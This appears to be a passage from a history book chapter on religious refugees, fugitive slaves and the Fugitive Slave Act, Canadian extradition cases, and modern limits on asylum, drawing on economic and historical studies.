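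Under the Peace of Westphalia, a Lutheran who lived near a border could cross it to worship on Sunday and return the same day. Only a politically divided region could offer such an easy form of exit. The treaty also gave serfs the right to emigrate and extended the religious peace to Calvinists, but it ruled out toleration of any other faith. A lord could still order some dissenters to leave.

In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Lutherans. The Peace of Westphalia entitled them to at least three years to settle their affairs, but he called them rebels and gave those without land eight days to leave. The king of Prussia invited them to East Prussia, where plague had killed much of the population. They travelled there in 26 groups of about 800 people between April and July 1732, according to *The Salzburg Protestants are Driven out of Austria and Settle in Prussia* (German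 History in Documents and Images).

### The Huguenots and their hosts

Louis XIV tried to stop most of his Protestant dissenters from leaving France. In October 1685 he revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had allowed the Huguenots to worship publicly since 1598. Under the text reproduced in Modern History Sourcebook's *Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*, men who tried to leave faced the galleys and women faced prison. Pastors who refused to convert, however, had to leave within a fortnight. Van der Linden (2022) explains in *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes* that the king feared they would preach resistance. He therefore expelled the people most likely to voice opposition and tried to keep the rest, who paid taxes and might have Catholic grandchildren.

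He had expected only debtors and people without property or skills to flee. In Normandy, eight navy ships patrolled the coast, and the authorities searched every vessel going down the Seine from Rouen for stowaways. By van der Linden's figures, about 150,000 of France's 730,000 Protestants, roughly one in five, had still escaped by 1700. Other historians put the number nearer 200,000.

Frederick William, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, responded to the revocation of the Edict of Nantes within three weeks. He was a Calvinist whose subjects were mostly Lutheran, and his lands had not recovered from the Thirty Years' War. In *The Edict of Potsdam*, which German History Intersections reproduces, he promised the refugees ships from Amsterdam, abandoned houses and free timber to repair them, and several years without most taxes. He also promised free entry to the guilds, money to start manufactories,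 and pastors who preached in French. The edict excluded Catholics from these benefits.

Between 16,000 and 20,000 Huguenots accepted Frederick William's invitation. By February 1686, less than four months after the edict, he had begun to refuse unskilled refugees. His sympathy for fellow Calvinists was probably sincere, but he also wanted taxpayers, soldiers and people who could make goods that Prussia was importing.

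In *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, Hornung (2014) tested whether Huguenot refugees made Prussian textile manufacturing more productive. He matched Prussian lists of the refugees from 1700 with a survey of 750 textile manufactories in 1802, and compared the value of each manufactory's output with the workers, looms and materials it used. A manufactory that produced more from the same inputs presumably had better methods. Each additional percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population in 1700 was associated with about 1.5 percent more output from the same inputs a century later. Huguenots made up an average of 5.8 percent of the population in towns that had taken them in, which implies a gain of about 9 percent.

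Officials might have sent the Huguenots to towns that were already promising. To address this, Hornung used each town's population losses in the Thirty Years' War, mostly from plague, because officials sent refugees to repopulate the towns that had lost the most people. He got almost the same result when he used only the differences in settlement that these losses predict. But he had figures on losses for only 71 towns, and the losses predict the Huguenot share rather weakly, scoring 5.7 on the usual measure of strength when economists generally want at least 10. The method also works only if the emptied towns had no other advantage, such as cheap buildings, that might have helped their weavers later.

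Frederick William would have seen little of this gain. Many of the manufactories he subsidised made luxuries that few Prussians could afford, and they often closed when the subsidies ran out. Some Lutherans and Catholics refused to buy from Huguenots. Hornung thinks the lasting benefit came from the local apprentices whom the refugees had to train as a condition of their funding.

A refuge that chooses people for their skills admits or rejects them regardless of their moral views, which helps to explain why a group's admission is such a poor predictor of whether it will later pursue reform. Huguenots who settled in South Carolina and at the Cape of Good Hope often became slaveholders. Piet Retief, who wrote the Boer trekkers' manifesto, was descended from one of these settlers.

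### What the exiles did for France

The loss of so many skilled people did not make Louis XIV reconsider. Van der Linden reports that the economic damage to France was limited, because war and taxation cost far more and Catholics quickly took over the trades that Protestants had dominated. The case counts against Turgot's prediction that rulers will become just in order to keep their subjects. Louis wanted the refugees back and repeatedly offered to return their property, but he would not let them worship.

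Some Huguenot exiles asked foreign rulers to force Louis XIV to restore Protestant worship in France. They lobbied William of Orange, the Dutch leader who became king of England in 1689 and led an alliance against France. The war lasted nine years, and the peace of 1697 did not restore Protestant worship.

Exiled pastors had more success with print. They wrote sermons that smugglers carried into France, where secret congregations without a minister read them aloud. The underground church lasted until the French crown recognised Protestant marriages in 1787. It depended on people who stayed and risked meeting in forests and caves, though printed works from abroad helped them keep going. It is hard to say how much the exiles or those who stayed contributed to the change of law a century later.

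Many of those sermons and pamphlets came from the Dutch Republic. Hoftijzer's *The Dutch Republic, Centre of the European Book Trade* puts its printers' output at more than 67,000 titles between 1601 and 1700. Many printers were refugees themselves, first from Antwerp and later from France. The national government regularly banned books, but it depended on provinces and cities to enforce the bans, and city magistrates often sympathised with the author or liked the revenue. Amsterdam's Calvinist ministers complained repeatedly about Willem Blaeu, who mass-produced Catholic prayer books, but the magistrates left him alone. When foreign diplomats objected to a pamphlet, Dutch officials replied that a fuss would only attract more readers.

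This tolerance was unreliable in a crisis, and the authorities made serious attempts to control the press in 1618, 1650 and 1672. Still, a writer silenced at home could usually find a printer. The pastor of Jacob Böhme's home town in Germany considered him a heretic, and the authorities there banned him from publishing. Embassy of the Free Mind's *Amsterdam as a haven* recounts that most of his works first appeared in Amsterdam, although he did not move there.

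De Boer (2023) argues in *The Early Modern Dutch Press in an Age of Religious Persecution* that persecuted minorities helped create a humanitarian culture in Europe by seeking support abroad. One of his examples is Jean-François Bion, a Catholic chaplain on a French galley. Bion watched the crew's commander order Huguenot prisoners whipped for refusing to kneel at Mass. He became a Protestant, fled to Geneva and published an account that soon appeared in French, Dutch, English and German. In it he asked readers to pity the Muslim slaves on board and the poor Catholics condemned for smuggling salt, as well as the Huguenots.

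Bion had come to sympathize with people well outside his new church. Much of the literature on persecution asked Protestants to care about other Protestants, which is much less demanding. De Boer argues that both appeals could appear in the same book, so readers who bought it out of concern for fellow Protestants also encountered the broader appeal.

### Massachusetts and Rhode Island

The Puritans who founded the Massachusetts Bay colony in 1630 had left England because they thought its church was corrupt. They wanted a place to practise what they believed was the right religion, and they had never offered anyone the freedom to practise a different one. Nathaniel Ward, one of their ministers, wrote in 1647 that people with other beliefs had "free liberty to keep away from us".

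Quakers kept coming to Puritan Massachusetts. They believed that God speaks to each person directly, which left ministers with little role. In 1658 the colony made it a capital crime for a banished Quaker to return, and it hanged four Quakers between 1659 and 1661. One was Mary Dyer, who left the safety of her home in Rhode Island and returned to Boston to protest against the law, knowing the penalty.

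The hangings ended after English Quakers appealed to Charles II, who ordered the colony to send accused Quakers to England for trial. But the colony kept whipping Quakers for years. As with slavery in the Caribbean, a distant government restrained a local one that answered mainly to the persecutors.

Rhode Island grew out of expulsions from the Puritan colonies. Massachusetts banished the minister Roger Williams in 1635, partly for saying that magistrates had no authority over religious belief, and he founded Providence the next year. Others whom the Puritans had driven out settled nearby. When the neighbouring colonies asked Rhode Island to expel its Quakers in 1657, its leaders replied that they had no law against what people said. They added that Quakers were losing interest in the colony because nobody there persecuted them.

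Rhode Island was generations ahead of most of Europe on religious freedom, but its record on slavery became one of the worst in North America. A 1652 law limited bondage to ten years, but nobody seems to have enforced it. Rhode Island merchants dominated the North American slave trade during the next century, and by 1807 they had sent out more than 900 voyages carrying over 100,000 Africans. Freedom of conscience protected the colony's critics of slavery, but for a long time it did very little for the enslaved.

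### Pennsylvania and slavery

William Penn, a Quaker who had been to prison for his religion, received Pennsylvania from the English crown in 1681. He welcomed anyone who believed in God. He also owned slaves, as did many of the leading settlers.

In 1688 four residents of Germantown, a settlement of Dutch and German speakers outside Philadelphia, wrote the *Germantown Protest* against slavery. Gerret Hendricks, Francis Daniel Pastorius and the brothers Derick and Abraham op de Graeff argued from the rule that we should treat others as we want to be treated. They wrote that people suffered in Europe for their conscience, while others suffered in Pennsylvania for the colour of their skin. They asked their fellow Quakers to explain how it was "that Christians have such a liberty to do so" (*1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*). They also pressed for reform by warning that reports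 of slavery horrified people in Europe and were discouraging some from emigrating.

The local monthly meeting found the question too weighty and sent the protest to the quarterly meeting in Philadelphia. The quarterly meeting also called it "a thing of too great a weight" and sent it to the Yearly Meeting, which declined to decide. The protest was then lost among the Quakers' papers until 1844. It shows that some settlers saw the wrong clearly within a few years of arriving, but it probably persuaded hardly anyone at the time.

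Other Quakers kept raising the subject. In 1696, after a protest by Cadwalader Morgan, the Yearly Meeting advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves. TriCollege Libraries' *Protest, 1688* identifies this advice as the meeting's first antislavery position, although it was not a ban. The meeting expelled one of its most furious critics, Benjamin Lay, in 1738. Twenty years later it barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business, and in 1776 it told local meetings to expel anyone who refused to free their slaves. The historian Jean Soderlund estimated that about 70 percent of the Yearly Meeting's leaders owned slaves around 1700 and only about 10 percent by the third quarter of the century.

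The Quakers gained a colony by emigrating, but ending slaveholding among them took 88 years of protest from within. Critics could raise their complaint at the same meeting every year, and once they had persuaded the meeting, it had the authority to discipline its members. If Lay and the other critics had left to found a purer settlement, slaveholding Quakers would have faced less opposition.

Quakers no longer controlled Pennsylvania's legislature when it passed its gradual abolition act in 1780. Many had given up their seats in 1756 rather than support a war, and the bill's main sponsor, George Bryan, was a Presbyterian, so the reform had spread beyond the Quakers who began it. The act was cautious, keeping existing slaves in bondage for life if their owners registered them and making the children of enslaved mothers serve until they were 28.

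Opposition to slavery also travelled back across the Atlantic. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher whose Huguenot parents had fled France when he was a small child, wrote pamphlets on the slave trade and sent them out widely. The English campaigner Thomas Clarkson got much of his early information from one of them. Nine of the twelve founders of the London committee against the slave trade, formed in 1787, were Quakers.

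Farther south, Quakers had less success, and many left. Thousands moved from North Carolina to Ohio and Indiana in the early nineteenth century, largely to get away from slavery. They built antislavery communities there, but North Carolina lost a large share of the white people most willing to oppose slavery.

### Groups that kept moving

The Hutterites, Anabaptists who own their property in common, relied on exit for almost four centuries. They formed around 1530 in Moravia, where nobles sheltered them because they were excellent craftsmen. After the Habsburgs expelled them in 1622, they survived in Hungary and Transylvania, then moved through Wallachia to the Russian Empire in 1770 and to Dakota in the 1870s. During the First World War, two young Hutterites died after the United States army imprisoned them for refusing to serve, and most of the colonies left for Canada. Hutterite colonies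 have grown from about 400 people at the founding in Dakota to around 50,000 today.

Mennonites, who are also Anabaptists, made similar bargains with rulers. Catherine the Great of Russia wanted farmers for newly conquered land and promised them exemption from military service. Her manifesto inviting foreign settlers forbade them to convert Orthodox Christians. When a later tsar introduced general conscription in the 1870s, about a third of the Mennonites in Russia left for North America. Several thousand moved on from Canada to Mexico and Paraguay in the 1920s, mainly because Canadian provinces wanted Mennonite children in English-speaking public schools.

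Emigration worked very well as a way to preserve a moral minority. It changed few people outside the groups, because they asked for an exemption and usually accepted isolation in return. For example, a tsar could excuse thousands of farmers from military service without other Russians having to consider whether war was wrong.

Mennonites who lived among other people had more influence. In the Netherlands they were secure enough to stay. *The Year 1625, the Dutch Republic, and Book History* (Driedger, 2023) presents evidence that Anabaptist authors, printers and booksellers were important to the wider book industry, on many subjects besides religion. In the United States, Mennonites and Quakers lobbied over the draft law of 1940, which let religious objectors of any denomination do civilian work instead of fighting.

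### Mill on the Mormons

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill asked what outsiders may do about a community that has left to live by rules the outsiders find abhorrent. His example was the Mormons, who had moved to the Utah desert after a mob killed their founder. Some of the men had several wives, and British writers were calling for an expedition to end the practice.

Mill thought Mormon polygamy directly breached the principle of liberty, because it bound women while releasing men from an equal obligation. But he opposed using force to end it. He argued that the women had entered these marriages as voluntarily as other women entered theirs, since custom taught all women that marriage was the one thing they needed. The Mormons had also left the societies that objected to them. He saw no reason to stop them from living under their own laws as long as they attacked no other nation and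 allowed "perfect freedom of departure" to anyone who was dissatisfied. Critics could send missionaries. He added that his argument against interference held only as long as those suffering under the bad law did not ask other communities for help.

Mill's argument depends mostly on these conditions, and Utah did not clearly meet them. A wife with small children, no money and a desert on every side was about as free to leave as Hume's peasant. Mill also described the Mormons as the first to make the place habitable, though Ute and Shoshone people had long lived there. He did not mention that the territory had legalised slavery in 1852 and that the small number of people enslaved there could not leave.

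The women's own views are harder to determine. Utah gave women the vote in 1870, and they did not use it to end polygamy. Congress took the vote away in 1887, in a law that also dissolved the church as a corporation and seized much of its property. The church officially gave up new plural marriages in 1890. Federal pressure also led some families to move to Mexico and Canada to continue the practice.

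### Where reform spread

Pennsylvania's Quakers differed from the Hutterites mainly in their demands and their contacts. They came to argue that no one should hold slaves, and they could write to fellow Quakers in London and most of the American colonies. They also had to govern alongside people of other faiths, who could take up the cause and pass it into law after the Quakers lost power.

Openness alone cannot explain the difference, since Rhode Island was as open as Pennsylvania and had many foreign contacts, often through the slave trade. Rhode Island also had Quakers, but its founders had agreed on little besides freedom of conscience. In Pennsylvania, the most powerful families belonged to a church that could eventually tell them to give up their slaves or leave the church. The Dutch Republic was more like Rhode Island. Its merchants kept trading in slaves even as its printers spread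 other people's ideas for reform widely.

A refuge also needs the power to keep its own laws. Some of the Salzburg Lutherans had settled in Georgia, where the colony's trustees in London banned slavery. In 1739 these settlers petitioned to keep the ban, partly because they thought slavery unjust and partly because they feared revolts. But other colonists wanted slaves, the trustees gave way, and slavery became legal in 1751.

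This evidence comes from a handful of cases, and Pennsylvania also had an advantage unrelated to its founders. Only about 2 percent of its people were enslaved in 1780, so abolition threatened far fewer fortunes than it would have in Virginia. Massachusetts, which had hanged Quakers, ended slavery through its courts in the early 1780s, faster than Pennsylvania did.

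## Fugitive slaves and the free-soil border

On one weekend in June 1844, a New Orleans newspaper advertised for eleven people who had escaped from slavery. One owner believed that a man named John was still in the city, using a forged pass. Another feared that a woman named Catherine was heading for a free state, and warned steamboat captains not to carry her. Eight river pilots had taken the boat they worked on and sailed into the Gulf of Mexico, and their owners thought they were bound for the Mexican coast.

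A fugitive who hid in a Southern city, as John apparently did, didn't have to cross a border, but he had no legal protection and depended on not being noticed. By 1810 more than a tenth of Black people in the slave states nearest the North were free, so a stranger with a plausible pass could look for work in Baltimore or Richmond without everyone taking him for a runaway.

The Northern states were free soil, meaning that their laws did not recognise slavery. But they shared a federal government with the slave states, and federal law let owners come and take escaped people back. Canada and Mexico were also free soil but had separate governments, and no law for returning fugitives was meant to apply there. They were the safest destinations, but also the hardest for most enslaved people to reach.

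### The law of return

Baker's *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* traces the legal problem to Article IV of the Constitution, under which a person who escaped from service in one state did not become free by reaching another. Congress passed a law in 1793 to enforce this rule through both state and federal courts. Hummel and Weingast's *The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* (2006) says that the free states cooperated at first, and that many even let Southerners bring slaves on visits, sometimes for up to nine months.

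The 1793 act did not require a jury, so a kidnapper could seize a free person and swear that he owned them. Northern legislatures responded with personal liberty laws, which gave an accused person rights such as a court hearing on their detention or a jury trial. The Supreme Court ruled on one of these laws in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), after a slave catcher took a woman and her children to Maryland without the certificate that Pennsylvania required. The Court sided with the slave catcher, holding that owners could recapture people by force without any legal process. But Justice Joseph Story also wrote in the Court's opinion that states had no duty to help. Seven Northern legislatures then forbade their officials to take part in recaptures or closed their jails to slave catchers.

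Southern politicians wanted a law whose enforcement did not depend on the states, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 gave that job to federal commissioners, part-time court officers who could issue warrants and summon bystanders to help. A slaveholder needed only an affidavit from his home state to claim someone. The accused could not testify and had no right to a jury. A commissioner earned $10 for sending someone back and $5 for releasing them. Opponents quoted in *The Fugitive Slave Law* (Blackett, 2018) called the difference a bribe. Anyone who obstructed a capture risked six months in prison, a $1,000 fine and another $1,000 in damages for each fugitive.

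Senator Thomas Pratt of Maryland also proposed an amendment requiring the Treasury to pay owners whenever Northern hostility kept them from recovering someone who had escaped. Senators from further south objected. Hopkins Turney of Tennessee warned that owners in the border states would stop trying to prevent escapes, and the government would end up buying and freeing those states' slaves. The amendment failed.

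### What escape did to prices

The chance that a man might run away lowered what a buyer would pay for him, so slave prices are indirect evidence of how much escape mattered. Suppose a man's work brings his owner $120 a year. At 10 percent interest, that income is worth $1,200 if it continues forever. If he has a chance p of escaping for good each year, the owner collects the first year's income with probability 1 − p, the second year's with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Adding up these payments, each discounted at 10 percent a year, gives Hummel and Weingast's formula:

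PVp = (1 − p) × PV0 × 0.10 / (0.10 + p)

PV0 is the price without the risk of escape, and PVp is the price with it. In Delaware, the 1850 census recorded 26 fugitives among 2,290 enslaved people. Hummel and Weingast assume that all 26 were men of prime working age and that such men made up a fifth of the enslaved population, which gives a yearly risk of 5.68 percent. That risk lowers the price of a man otherwise priced at $1,200 to about $722 (0.9432 × 1,200 × 0.10 / 0.1568). The table applies the same calculation to other states.

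| State | Fugitives in the 1850 census | Yearly risk, prime-age men | Price of a $1,200 man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 26 | 5.68% | $722 |
| Maryland | 279 | 1.54% | $1,024 |
| Missouri | 60 | 0.34% | $1,157 |
| Virginia | 83 | 0.09% | $1,188 |
| South Carolina | 16 | 0.02% | $1,197 |

These risks are somewhat too high if the census counted every escape, because only 70 to 80 percent of runaways were men in their prime. If the share was 75 percent, Delaware's risk falls to about 4.3 percent and the price rises to $806, still a third below the risk-free price.

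Actual prices fit the formula less well than Hummel and Weingast suggest. In the late 1840s a prime field hand cost about 12 percent more in Charleston than in Richmond, and they think the risk of escape roughly accounts for such gaps. But the table implies a difference of less than 1 percent between Virginia and South Carolina. A 12 percent gap would require more than ten times as many escapes from Virginia as the census recorded. The census certainly missed some, but factors such as better cotton land further south probably explain most of the gap.

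*Slave Escape, Prices, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* (Lennon 2016) tests whether the risk of escape lowered slave prices. If it did, the act should have raised prices by making escape harder, most of all near the North. Lennon found that prices in the northern slave states rose by up to 35 percent relative to those further south. Newspapers also carried fewer advertisements for runaways, and owners offered smaller rewards. In an earlier draft, he estimated that the act removed between 23 and 27 percent of the price difference between the regions. Since the act did not end escape, he regarded this as a minimum for the share of the difference that escape had caused.

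The direction of this effect is believable, but 35 percent seems very large. The formula produces such a rise only if a yearly risk of about 3 percent disappears completely, and in the 1850 census only Delaware's risk was that high. Slaveholders may have feared escape more than the recorded numbers justified, or the numbers may be much too low.

### How well the act worked

The census recorded 1,011 fugitives in 1850 and 803 in 1860, although the enslaved population had grown by more than a fifth. At the 1850 rate, the 1860 count would have been 1,248. Hummel and Weingast consider this probably the best sign that the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 deterred people from escaping.

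Local reports often describe a rise in escapes. *1850 Fugitive Slave Act*, a short history of the Ohio Valley borderland, cites the historian Blaine Hudson for a 53 percent increase in escapes from Kentucky after 1850. The census also shows a rise in some states, despite the national decline. Between the two counts, recorded escapes rose from 96 to 119 in Kentucky, from 60 to 99 in Missouri and from 83 to 117 in Virginia. They fell from 279 to 115 in Maryland, which accounts for most of the national decline. With only two years to compare, it is hard to tell whether the act deterred people in Maryland but failed further west, or whether Maryland's census takers were less thorough the second time.

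Most people whom slave catchers found were returned to slavery. The historian Stanley Campbell traced 332 cases from the ten years after the act passed, and 298 of them, about 90 percent, ended that way. Of the 332 cases, 191 went before a federal tribunal. In the other 141, owners or their agents seized people without any hearing. Of the 34 people who were not returned, rescuers freed 22, the authorities released 11, and one escaped alone.

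In *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860*, Wingert (2023) rechecked the federal cases using digitised newspapers. Campbell had counted some people twice and mistaken some kidnappings for official renditions. Wingert found 135 federal cases, in which the authorities returned 107 people, or 79 percent.

These rates cover only people who had already been caught. Historians estimate that 1,000 to 3,000 people escaped to the North each year, or 10,000 to 30,000 over the decade. Campbell's 298 returns are only 1 to 3 percent of that total. He surely missed many private seizures, but most people who reached the North stayed free. Getting there was the more dangerous part. More than 50,000 people a year ran away for some length of time, and most were back within weeks or months.

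Peter Green, aged 23, carefully planned his escape from western Virginia in 1850. He carried forged papers, an atlas, and a written record of the mileage to Richmond. According to Blackett, he got about a hundred miles before someone stopped him as he tried to buy a train ticket.

### Canada's courts

Canada had no law for returning slaves, but it did extradite criminals, so a slaveholder could try to recover a fugitive by accusing them of a crime. Modern extradition can be misused in the same way.

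Thornton and Lucie Blackburn had escaped from Kentucky and were living in Detroit when slave catchers found them in 1833. A crowd attacked the jail to free Thornton, and both Blackburns crossed the river to Upper Canada, now southern Ontario. American officials demanded them as criminals. The lieutenant-governor, Sir John Colborne, refused because they would go back to slavery, a harsher punishment than Canadian law allowed. Parks Canada's *Thornton and Lucie Blackburn National Historic Persons* notes that the government defended them against extradition twice. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thornton and Lucie Blackburn* explains that the demands led the government to adopt its first policy for receiving refugees. The couple settled in Toronto and started the city's first cab company.

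Nelson Hackett fled from Arkansas to Canada in 1841, and his owner accused him of theft. Governor General Charles Bagot ordered his return in January 1842, although Canada had no extradition agreement with the United States. Officials relied on an 1833 Upper Canadian statute on fugitive offenders, which did not mention escaped slaves and which the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *HACKETT, NELSON* calls ambiguous. In Arkansas his captors whipped him publicly several times, and his owner sold him to Texas, where he escaped again and disappeared from the record. The historian Michael Pierce told a newspaper, in remarks repeated by Face2Face Africa, that Hackett was the only enslaved person Canada ever sent back.

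That August, Britain and the United States signed the Webster-Ashburton Treaty, which provided for the return of people accused of murder, robbery and several other crimes. It did not exempt fugitives from slavery. The Nelson Hackett Project's *Hackett and the Webster-Ashburton Treaty* describes how abolitionists used Hackett's case to campaign for an exemption. The House of Commons voted the exemption down by 59 to 25, because the government feared that the American Senate would reject the whole treaty.

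The foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, promised that Britain would never return anyone for taking something they needed to escape, such as a horse or boat. Requests had to come from the American federal government, and London would review each one. British leaders also privately told abolitionists that no more fugitives would be returned to slavery, according to LaborOnline's *Marked, Unmarked, Remembered* (2025). When Florida asked the Bahamas in 1843 for a fugitive accused of murder, colonial officials refused to act on an indictment without seeing the evidence.

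The hardest case, in 1860, was that of John Anderson, who had killed a white farmer in Missouri seven years earlier when the farmer tried to stop his escape. The treaty covered this crime, and in December a Toronto court ruled that Canada should give him up. In *Fugitives in Canada*, the Louisville Journal predicted that the ruling would be very important to slaveholders if it survived an appeal. Abolitionists took the case to London, where a British court overruled the Canadian judges in Anderson's favor. Many people resented this as interference in Canada's affairs, according to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *John Anderson extradition case*. A second Toronto court freed him on a technicality in February 1861. Finkelman (1995), in *Anderson Case and Rights in Canada and England*, calls this the last attempt to remove a fugitive slave from Canada.

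Canada did protect fugitives, and slaveholders apparently recovered only one person through its courts or officials. But for years this protection depended on promises and on officials' willingness to examine what lay behind a criminal charge.

### How many reached Canada and Mexico

Abolitionists put the Black population of Canada West, as Upper Canada was called after 1841, at about 30,000 in 1852. Historians long accepted that 40,000 Black people lived there in 1860, most of them fugitives and their children. Wayne, in *The Black Population of Canada West*, counted 17,053 in the handwritten returns of the 1861 census. He thinks there were at most about 23,000, allowing for those the census missed and those who passed as white.

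The census did not ask who had escaped from slavery, so Wayne worked it out from the numbers of men and women. Among those who named a slave state as their birthplace, there were 324 men and 197 women. He assumed that free Black men and women emigrated in equal numbers, while fugitives included three men for every woman. If x is the number of fugitive women and y the number of free women, then:

x + y = 197

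3x + y = 324

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2x = 127, so there were about 64 fugitive women and 190 fugitive men, together 49 percent of the Southern-born. Many other Black residents came from the Northern states or had been born in Canada, so fugitives made up slightly under 20 percent of the Black population, or between 3,300 and 4,500 people. Wayne puts the share at 30 to 40 percent if their children are counted.

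This result depends heavily on the assumed share of men. That share may have been lower because families may have found it easier to travel together from the Northern states, where many fugitives had been living for years. If two thirds of those who reached Canada were men, the same calculation raises the fugitives' share from 20 to about 29 percent. The census also came too early to count some late arrivals. In April 1861, The Liberator's *Fugitive Slaves flee to Canada* reported that 106 fugitives had left Chicago for Canada in one night and that 306 had left Detroit within a few days. Even with these additions, the older view that there were tens of thousands of fugitives looks wrong.

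Most Black residents stayed in Canada after the Civil War, although white Canadians did not always welcome them. *To Canada and Back Again*, from the Canadian Museum of Immigration at Pier 21, records that some residents of Canada West petitioned during the war to close the border to all new Black immigrants.

Mexico abolished slavery in 1829 and refused to return runaways. The historian Alice Baumgartner estimates in *South to Freedom* (2020) that 3,000 to 5,000 people escaped there. Few records survive, so this figure is less certain than Wayne's. Many of the fugitives could find work only as indebted servants or as soldiers guarding the frontier, and slave catchers crossed the Rio Grande to look for them. In 1855 a force of Texans, probably hoping in part to seize fugitives, burned the Mexican town of Piedras Negras. Mexico's law was as firm as Canada's, but its government had much less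 control over its border.

### Slavery's retreat from the border

Besides freeing people who escaped, flight may have helped to end slavery. Hummel and Weingast argue that the risk of escape pushed slavery away from the North. Between 1830 and 1860, the enslaved share of the population fell from 4.3 to 1.6 percent in Delaware, from 23.0 to 12.7 percent in Maryland and from 17.5 to 9.7 percent in Missouri, while it stayed near a third in the slave states as a whole. Deep South politicians had reason to worry, since a state with few slaveholders might stop voting with other slave states to protect slavery.

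Missouri fits this argument poorly. Its enslaved population more than quadrupled over those thirty years, and the enslaved share of the population fell only because free settlers arrived even faster. In Maryland the number of enslaved people did fall, from about 103,000 to 87,000, so flight may have mattered more there.

An owner who feared that an enslaved person would escape had two main options. He could sell them to a cotton planter hundreds of miles from any border, which protected his money and made their life worse. Or he could promise them freedom after a certain number of years, which gave them a reason to stay. Both happened as slavery declined in Maryland. Sales separated some people from their families for good, while others gained their freedom, and by 1860 almost half of the state's Black people were free.

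The retreat did not reliably lead to abolition either. Maryland and Missouri abolished slavery themselves near the end of the Civil War, but Delaware, which had the highest escape rate and the fewest slaves, kept it until the Thirteenth Amendment.

### Fugitives as witnesses

Frederick Douglass escaped from Maryland in 1838 and became the best-known speaker against slavery in the country. When he published his life story in 1845, he named his owner, which made him easier to find, so he went to Britain and stayed until supporters there bought his freedom. In 1848 William and Ellen Craft travelled openly by train and boat from Georgia to Philadelphia. Ellen, who was very light-skinned, dressed as a sick white gentleman, and William posed as her slave. Abolitionists widely celebrated their escape. In 1854 Benjamin Drew toured Canada West to interview fugitives and published their accounts.

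In Hirschman's terms, fugitives who used their safety to attack slavery were émigrés. Most fugitives had to find work and avoid notice, and we know little about what they told their neighbours. It is very hard to measure how many minds the famous fugitive narratives changed. But slaveholders regularly claimed that enslaved people were contented, and fugitives who had risked their lives to escape could contradict them from experience.

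### Northern resistance

Newspapers also showed the return of fugitives to Northerners who had never met one. The first case under the Fugitive Slave Act, in 1850, sent James Hamlet from New York back to slavery in Maryland. According to Dickinson College's *1850 Fugitive Slave Law*, a New York newspaper printed an engraving of him in chains, which an abolitionist paper then reprinted.

Wingert's account of the hearings explains why the act was so difficult to enforce. Senator James Mason of Virginia had wanted at least one commissioner in every Northern county. Only about forty ever handled a fugitive case, and four of them ordered half of all the renditions. Many others feared for their legal practices or political careers. When two Kentuckians came to the office of Phineas Wilcox in Columbus, Ohio, he told them to seize the runaways themselves, locked the door and galloped out of town.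 (He later said he had gone to look at some land.)

Black activists watched the federal offices and fetched lawyers when they saw a case coming. The act gave the accused no right to a defence, but about two thirds of them had a lawyer because commissioners gave way to local pressure. Delay cost slaveholders money. One Virginian spent $1,450 to recover two people and then sold them for $1,500. At least 18 claimants also faced charges such as kidnapping or assault in Northern courts. Those who helped fugitives risked much less in practice than the act's penalties suggested. An Indiana jury agreed to convict one man only if the court cancelled his fine and sentenced him to a single hour, served in the courtroom.

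In the 1850s the federal government sided with slaveholders, and states, towns and juries obstructed it. A fugitive in Ohio was safer because Ohio's government and people could refuse to cooperate with Washington. This counts against the view that reform depends on central power.

Wingert argues that this resistance helped cause secession. Slaveholders controlled the federal government for most of the decade and still couldn't make Northerners obey, so some concluded that the Union was no longer much use to them. Georgia's secession convention said that Northerners "wholly disregarded" owners' right to recapture runaways and that the federal government was powerless to enforce it. This helps explain why the Deep South, which lost very few people to escape, complained the loudest.

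Secession documents were public justifications, though, and a broken constitutional promise to return fugitives was easier to defend as a reason for seceding than a lost election. Lincoln's victory was the immediate cause of secession, and the quarrel over slavery in the western territories would have existed even if nobody had escaped. Escapes probably made secession more likely, but nobody can say by how much. If they did, they also helped bring on the war that ended slavery.

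### The people who could not run

The strongest reason to doubt that exit alone could have ended slavery is that so few people escaped. During the 1850s the enslaved population grew by about 75,000 a year, 25 times the highest estimate of yearly escapes. Those who got away were mostly young men who lived near a border. Women made up about a quarter of runaways, partly because a mother had to leave her children behind or try to take them with her.

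Families who escaped together could still be separated. Federal authorities in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, sent Abby Franklin and her husband back to slavery in Maryland without their infant child.

Distance and danger, rather than a lack of desire, kept most enslaved people from escaping. During the Civil War, Union armies brought free soil within a few days' walk of people who had lived hundreds of miles from it, and several hundred thousand, including many women and children, fled to Union lines.

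## How states reach people who have left

A fugitive who crossed the Detroit River in 1850 needed neither a passport nor a visa to enter Canada. Britain turned away no refugees for most of the nineteenth century, which is how Mazzini and Marx came to live in London. The world is still politically fragmented, with nearly 200 states, but a person who wants to leave one usually needs another's permission before setting out.

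### A right to leave but not to arrive

European governments brought in passport checks as a security measure during the First World War and kept them afterwards. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country and to seek asylum in another, but it does not require any state to let them in.

Most people from poor or repressive countries need a visa to enter a rich one. Consular officials refuse applicants who seem unlikely to go home, and dissidents often fit that description. Hardly any country issues visas to people so that they can claim asylum, yet a person generally has to be in a country to claim asylum there.

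Airlines and shipping companies do much of the enforcement. In 1987 Britain began fining them £1,000 for each passenger without proper papers, soon after a group of Tamils landed in London and claimed asylum. European Union rules now require fines of several thousand euros. If a ticket earns an airline €500 and the fine is €3,000, the airline loses money on average by carrying any passenger with more than a one in six chance of bringing a fine. A check-in clerk therefore has good reason to refuse anyone whose papers look doubtful. The clerk has no training in asylum law, and the passenger cannot appeal in time to catch the flight. People who can't board a plane often pay a smuggler instead, at a much higher price.

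### Which dissenters qualify for asylum

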